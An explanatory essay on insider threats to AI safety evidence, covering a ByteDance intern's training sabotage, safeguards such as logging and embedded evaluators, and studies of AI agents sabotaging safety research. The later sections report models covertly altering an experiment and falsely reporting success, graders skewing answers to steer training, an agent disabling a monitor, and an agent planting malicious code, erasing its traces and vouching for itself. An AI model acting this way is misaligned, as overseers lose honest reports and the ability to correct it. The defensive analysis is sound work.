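ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August. It said rumours that the case involved over 8,000 graphics processors and millions of dollars in losses were "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. The company said the case had harmed only a research project in its commercial technology team, not its official projects or online business.

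According to Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (2024), ByteDance alleged in an internal memo of 5 November that Tian was unhappy with how the company allocated resources and deliberately tampered with code in June and July 2024. The company sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

The court found that Tian had breached his contract, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of what ByteDance sought, and to forfeit his wages. The size of the award doesn't show how much of the memo the court accepted.

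Tian has since admitted some of the conduct in an interview with Bloomberg, but reports of the interview differ. According to am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, he said he had thought other people's research less valuable than his own and had deliberately disrupted and contaminated their training to free computing power for himself. 聯合新聞網 reported that he said he had shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers. It matters whether he shut down the project or contaminated it, because its owner would know about a shutdown but might unknowingly report misleading results from a contaminated project.

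Neither account suggests that an outsider directed Tian. A grievance alone can make someone a compromised insider, but he seems to have wanted to redirect computing power rather than to harm ByteDance, so his case is at the edge of the definition.

Sabotage of this kind can also direct suspicion at the victim. Suppose 5% of a researcher's training runs normally fail, and a saboteur raises the rate to 20%. Over 40 runs, the expected number of failures rises from two to eight. Without sabotage, the chance of eight or more failures would be only about 0.1%, so a manager who counted failures by person would have good reason to examine the researcher's work, while the saboteur's own runs would look normal. To identify the saboteur, the manager would need a record of who had changed the code or machines used in the failed runs.

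Someone could also deceive a safety team less noticeably by contaminating the training of a model that monitors other models for dangerous behaviour. The monitoring model might then miss a few kinds of danger while still performing well on ordinary tests, and a researcher who honestly reported its good results would mislead the team without knowing it.

### What developers promise

AI companies' security commitments concentrate on theft, particularly of model weights. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2, May 2025), Anthropic set a security standard for models that posed a higher risk of misuse. The standard covered basic insider risk but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a category that included anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. These people are best placed to steal the weights, and some may also be able to tamper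 with tests. Anthropic was candid in excluding them, since few companies could promise to stop a state-backed employee with legitimate access.

In August, a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced a further "internal security sprint". Better access controls would also help protect test results, but only if those results are on the list of things to protect.

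A regulator could ask a developer for evidence about insider risk, as well as a promise to manage it. Useful evidence would include how many people can alter an evaluation after it has run, whether any of them also approve the results, how many results someone else has repeated, and how often staff detected planted errors. These suggestions are inferences from the methods already described, and a developer could provide most of this evidence without revealing how its models work.

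Logging needs some adaptation for AI evaluations, because repeating a computer test can be cheap and the results vary from run to run. Suppose that a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, and that the company will release it if it succeeds no more than once in 20 attempts. An honest test has about a 7% chance of passing the model. An insider who runs the test ten times and files only the best result has a 51% chance of getting at least one pass:

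1 − (1 − 0.069)¹⁰ ≈ 0.51

Every figure in her report would be genuine. To catch her, the system has to log the start of each run automatically, before anyone knows the result. It should also record hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions. The safety team can then check that all ten runs used the same model, and that it is the model the company plans to release. If the insider can run the test on a machine outside the logging system, she can look for random settings that happen to produce the result she wants, then use them in the recorded run. The team should choose those settings itself to prevent this.

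### Evaluators with an employee's access

A company can also embed outside evaluators, giving them much the same access as its own staff. Outside evaluators usually test a model through an interface or read a report the company has written. Embedded evaluators could also read the original logs and internal discussions of surprising results, rerun tests, and ask engineers why they discarded particular runs. Similarly, the CIA would have learned more about Curveball if German intelligence had let it question him.

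The evaluator doesn't need to check every safety claim. If one claim in ten fails to match the underlying records, tracing 20 randomly chosen claims gives an 88% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The evaluator must draw the sample, because the company could choose claims it has already prepared for checking.

Embedded evaluators would still depend on the company. Company staff would create their accounts, and evaluators can't search a system that nobody has mentioned to them. They would probably use the company's test environments, so a rigged sandbox would mislead them too. They would also need engineers to help them understand the code. Evaluators can reduce this dependence by comparing independent records. For example, billing records for computing power should roughly match the list of test runs, so an unexplained week of heavy use may mean that somebody left runs off the list.

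The terms of access matter as much as its breadth. An evaluator has a reason to be agreeable if the company can remove them at a week's notice or if their firm hopes for another contract. The company might also insist on approving anything the evaluator publishes. Because it wanted the case to continue, the CIA accepted terms from Zhomov that kept it from questioning him properly. To avoid a similar position, an evaluator could agree in advance to publish any refusal of access, without the confidential details.

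Evaluators with this much access would be insiders themselves. A rival company or a foreign government could try to recruit them, and they could steal secrets or give a misleading verdict. The AI laboratory therefore has a fair reason to log what evaluators read. It shouldn't show those logs to the managers whose work the evaluators are checking, because the managers could learn which results are under suspicion.

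### Evaluations in trusted hardware

Some researchers have proposed using trusted execution environments to reduce the need to trust whoever runs a test. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's administrator. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running.

In one possible evaluation, the developer and an outside evaluator agree on the test code. The developer loads the encrypted model and the evaluator loads encrypted questions, so neither can see the other's secrets. The protected hardware runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. Anyone can then check the signature using the hardware manufacturer's public key. An insider who changed a failing score to a pass would invalidate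 the signature.

The method would prevent forged results, but not a badly chosen or rigged test. A signature can establish that a particular program produced a score from a particular file. If the questions are too easy, or the developer has trained the model on them, the score will be authentic but misleading. Signed temperature readings would not have revealed the magnesium oxide boards in Celotex's wall. Users also need to know that the company is running the model it tested, which requires another attestation from the machines that serve the model to customers.

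Security researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware protections of such environments, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine, and a laboratory insider may have the physical access to do this. The evaluator could run the test in a data centre that the developer doesn't control, but the developer would then have to send its model weights there in encrypted form. For a routine test, it may take fewer resources to have a second person repeat it on a model whose hash both have checked.

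### California's whistleblower rules

A colleague may be the first to notice a false result. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some such colleagues legal protection. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The act forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with power to investigate. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that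 it would have dismissed her anyway.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly. They may not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

The rules protect only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who discovers that a colleague has altered a result will usually qualify, but a contractor or an engineer on another team who notices the same alteration may not. However, California's general whistleblower law protects many employees who report illegal conduct.

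A false test result is also not necessarily illegal. The act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but it makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Statements by managers whom an insider has deceived might well qualify. An employee may also suspect the insider only because of a strange log entry, without knowing whether the danger is catastrophic. A company that wants employees to report such evidence should protect them under its own policy, without requiring them to decide first whether anyone has broken the law.

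## AI systems that produce safety evidence

Safety teams at AI companies now get some of their evidence from AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its Claude models to write research code, generate training data, monitor other agents and assess newly trained models. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that an automated audit at its usual pre-release settings produced about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Few teams could read that many transcripts closely, so safety teams also depend on the auditing agent's scores and summary.

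Companies may also use AI to write the documents that argue a model is safe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that such a document no longer shows that anybody understands the argument. A model can therefore mislead a safety team at the same points as an employee, while running the test, recording the result or writing the summary.

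### The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests

The most direct evidence on whether models do this comes from *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published in April 2026. The Institute tested four Claude models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete a whole task alone. The 297 scenarios varied the research's purpose, its method, and whether it threatened the model's own continued operation.

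In the first design, the models had opportunities to sabotage the research but were not encouraged to do so. The testers found no sabotage by any of the four models. Their AI grader flagged some runs, but human reviewers attributed the flags to the grader's mistakes.

This result is stronger evidence against frequent sabotage than against rare sabotage. If the scenarios count as 297 independent trials, a model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing none. At that rate, a company whose agents ran 10,000 safety tasks a month would have about 100 sabotaged tasks.

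In the second design, the tested model took over partway through a task, after a realistic history written by another model in which an agent was already sabotaging the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The testers also compared each model's reasoning text with what it told the user. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, the two disagreed 65% of the time for Mythos Preview and 5 to 8% of the time for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a difference UK AISI can't explain.

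When asked, all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use. The full paper, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, reports that Opus 4.7 unusually often showed signs of recognising the tests without being asked. Opus 4.7 had the best results, but this recognition makes them the hardest to interpret. The models seldom recognised that somebody else had written the earlier history, so noticing that probably doesn't explain Opus 4.7's result of zero.

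The Institute advises caution because it tested a limited range of scenarios and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It also doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. All four models sometimes left tasks partly finished, which could be ordinary failure or covert obstruction.

### Covert changes to a research project

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's research blog. They deliberately searched for situations in which models misbehave. In one fictional scenario, a model has spent two months as the main research agent on a project at an AI company. The team plans to train another model in a way that removes its internal representations of introspection. According to the project's records, the agent has objected that this would stop the other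 model from saying that it withdraws consent. The project lead has overruled the objection, and the experiment will run that night.

In the main example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that the planned change had no effect, then reported a successful run. It disclosed this only after the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary left anything out. Without those questions, the team would have believed the training had worked.

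The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. GPT-5.5, one of the 12, also acted as the grader that sorted the transcripts, including its own. These are some of the results:

| Model | Covert changes (of 20 runs) | Unauthorised changes disclosed to the team (of 20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
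| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |

None of the other seven models made a covert change either. The disclosed changes also overrode the researchers' decision, but they damaged the evidence much less because the team knew the run had not gone as planned.

These figures are not a reliable ranking of the models. A model that makes covert changes in 14% of runs would still make none in a set of 20 runs about 5% of the time. The researchers had also refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another scenario might have led a different model to make covert changes. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test, but it made covert changes about as often in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8).

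Critics have long objected to drawing conclusions from hand-picked scenarios. In a report quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the AI Security Institute itself complained that many such tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions. The objection applies to any estimate of how often Gemini would falsely report success in ordinary work. It is weaker against the finding that a widely used model can do so in a plausible setting, because one example is enough to show that.

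### Graders that changed their answers

A second experiment in the same paper did have a control condition. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as to help maintain a surveillance system, on ethical grounds. The graders only had to say whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

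In one version, the researchers told the grader that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of calls. When they reversed the consequence, so that a "yes" would count against the behaviour, its error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Both versions had the same transcripts and the same correct answer, so difficulty in understanding the transcripts can't explain the change.

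A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, although it then often declined to answer. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, Claude graders mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong answer in 26.7% of calls. In the original test, the four reported graders from other companies had far lower error rates, between 1.1% and 14.4%. But the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other topics might affect other companies' models more.

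Lynch and colleagues point out that the two problems could occur together. A research agent could sabotage an experiment, and a grader that leaned towards the same objection could fail to report it. The safety team would then have two pieces of misleading evidence that seemed to support each other.

### Apollo's insider-risk categories

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has argued that governments should treat models with access to sensitive systems as potential insiders. In the memorandum on misaligned AI, Pistillo and colleagues match behaviours that researchers have observed in tests with existing categories of insider risk:

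| Behaviour of a model | Corresponding insider risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission | Unauthorised disclosure (a leak) |
| Blackmailing developers or users | Unauthorised disclosure (a leak) |
| Tampering with a task, research or a system | Sabotage, or an intentional or unintentional cyber threat |
| Copying itself elsewhere | Unauthorised disclosure, a cyber threat or theft |
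| Making mistakes with sensitive information | Accidental disclosure (a spill) or improper safeguarding |

The mapping is useful because official definitions of insider risk don't require malice, so an organisation can act on a model's behaviour without first deciding whether software can have intentions. However, the mapping has no separate category for false safety evidence, which would fall under sabotage or possibly mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues also accept that misbehaviour in an adversarial test does not show that a model will misbehave in use.

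Models and people can cause similar damage, but an investigator needs different methods to find out why it happened. Calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people therefore goes too far.

### Deception, error and chasing a score

A model can report something false because it lacks information or misreads a file. It can also do so because of how it was trained. Developers often reward models for measured success, and a model may then satisfy the measure without doing the job. For example, one of the models in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment was asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled much of what the monitor was supposed to detect and reported the problem solved. The researchers had trained that model to commit sabotage, but a model that was only trying to stop the crashes could have done the same.

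An investigator can separate these explanations by rerunning the task with one circumstance changed, as Lynch and colleagues did with their graders. If the false result disappears when the truth no longer has an unwelcome consequence, ignorance is a poor explanation. If it disappears when the agent can no longer see how its work will be scored, score-chasing is more likely. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a similar test of a model that sometimes disclosed wrongdoing. Given the same information, the model disclosed it in 88% of runs when the recipient was the company's board, 23% when it was a regulator and 11% when it was a landlord. In its own explanations, the model endorsed many motives at once, which would not have revealed this pattern.

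Some cases fall between error and deceit. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. The Institute later replayed the episode with added statements that the target was a real person. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), these statements did not reduce the rate of attacks, and the model justified the attacks by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. In September, Anthropic had named "biased reasoning" as a recurring problem in other incidents. A team that found this pattern in a model's safety reports should distrust the model's favourable conclusions, whether or not the team considered them lies.

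A person may also have altered the model. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, and these misbehaved much less on most tasks unrelated to the company. An insider with access to training could do something similar. A cruder method is to change the agent's standing instructions. The team should compare the hash of the model in use with that of the approved version, then give a clean copy of the approved version the same task and instructions. If only the copy in use produces false results, investigators should find out who could have changed it. If both do, the fault is probably in the approved model or the instructions, although someone could have tampered with the model before it was approved.

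### Human methods that carry over

Separating whoever produces evidence from whoever checks it still makes sense when either is a model, but the checker has to be good enough. In Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, neither advanced models nor people with AI assistance reliably caught the sabotage in sabotaged versions of nine research projects. AI checkers also raise false alarms. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an earlier round of sabotage tests in which people reviewed a sample of the runs an AI grader had flagged and found that every flag in the sample was wrong.

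Known-answer tests suit models well because a team can easily plant thousands of cases. Treutlein and colleagues used one to test Anthropic's auditors, who had to tell the three saboteurs from two harmless models. A researcher working with the automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts had usually recorded sabotage by the other two, but its overall report left this out, much as the CIA's doubts about Curveball weakened as they passed up the chain of command. The test shows only that the audit can catch saboteurs that were not trained to conceal their sabotage.

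Models may recognise planted cases, which would weaken the test. Houston's forensic analysts spotted about 5% of the cases planted in their work, but all four models in the Institute's sabotage tests could pick out the test scenarios when asked. Using real past tasks with known results would make planted cases harder to recognise.

A company can keep more complete logs of an agent than of an employee, because it can record each command and often the agent's reasoning text. The logs need to be stored where the agent can't alter them. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent in the Mythos 5 incident rewrote the project's public history to remove evidence after a bystander warned about its code. Reasoning text may also become less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports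 that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

A good log also lets investigators restart a suspect model from the moment before the act, which they cannot do with a person. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic did this, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. A safety team could use replays to learn whether a false report was a rare slip or the model's usual behaviour.

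### Human methods that don't

Investigators exposed Ames through bank deposits that exceeded his salary, but a model has no finances to check. Financial checks are still useful for screening people who can alter the model or its instructions.

Interviews are unreliable too. When the Institute's researchers asked Mythos 5 whether going ahead would cause harm, it often said yes, then continued the attack. Gemini answered direct questions truthfully in the main example but lied in other runs. A team should use a model's answers as leads to check against the logs, as it would with a human suspect.

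Testing a model before use is the nearest equivalent to a background check. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An employee's years of honest work are also evidence about their future conduct, but a new version of a model may behave quite differently from the last one, so each version needs its own record.

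### When copies agree

When a company asks several copies of a model to check a result, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent checkers, because the copies can make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10% of results are false, and that a checking model approves 95% of sound results and 20% of false ones. One approval reduces the chance that a result is false from 10% to about 2.3%. Approvals from three independent checkers would reduce it to about 0.1%. If the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at about 2.3%. Real copies vary a little from run to run, so repeating the check can help catch random mistakes, but not faults that all the copies share.

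Different models share many faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. If the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time, but two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer, and when they were more accurate, so a more accurate model will not necessarily be a more independent checker.

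*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Legal questions are very different from safety research, but a safety team that outvotes a lone dissenting model could also reject a correct answer. The team should have a person check the dissenting model's reasons against the original records.

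The team also needs to know who or what made each confirmation. The Mythos 5 agent used a second account to vouch for its malicious code, then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

Shared faults also complicate the search for clusters of anomalies. If 50 technicians use the same faulty model to write their reports, counting anomalies by person will spread the model's errors among all 50, and perhaps no one will stand out. Or the heaviest user may look like a compromised insider. A team can avoid this by recording the model version, its instructions and the person who started each task, then counting anomalies separately for each version, set of instructions and person.
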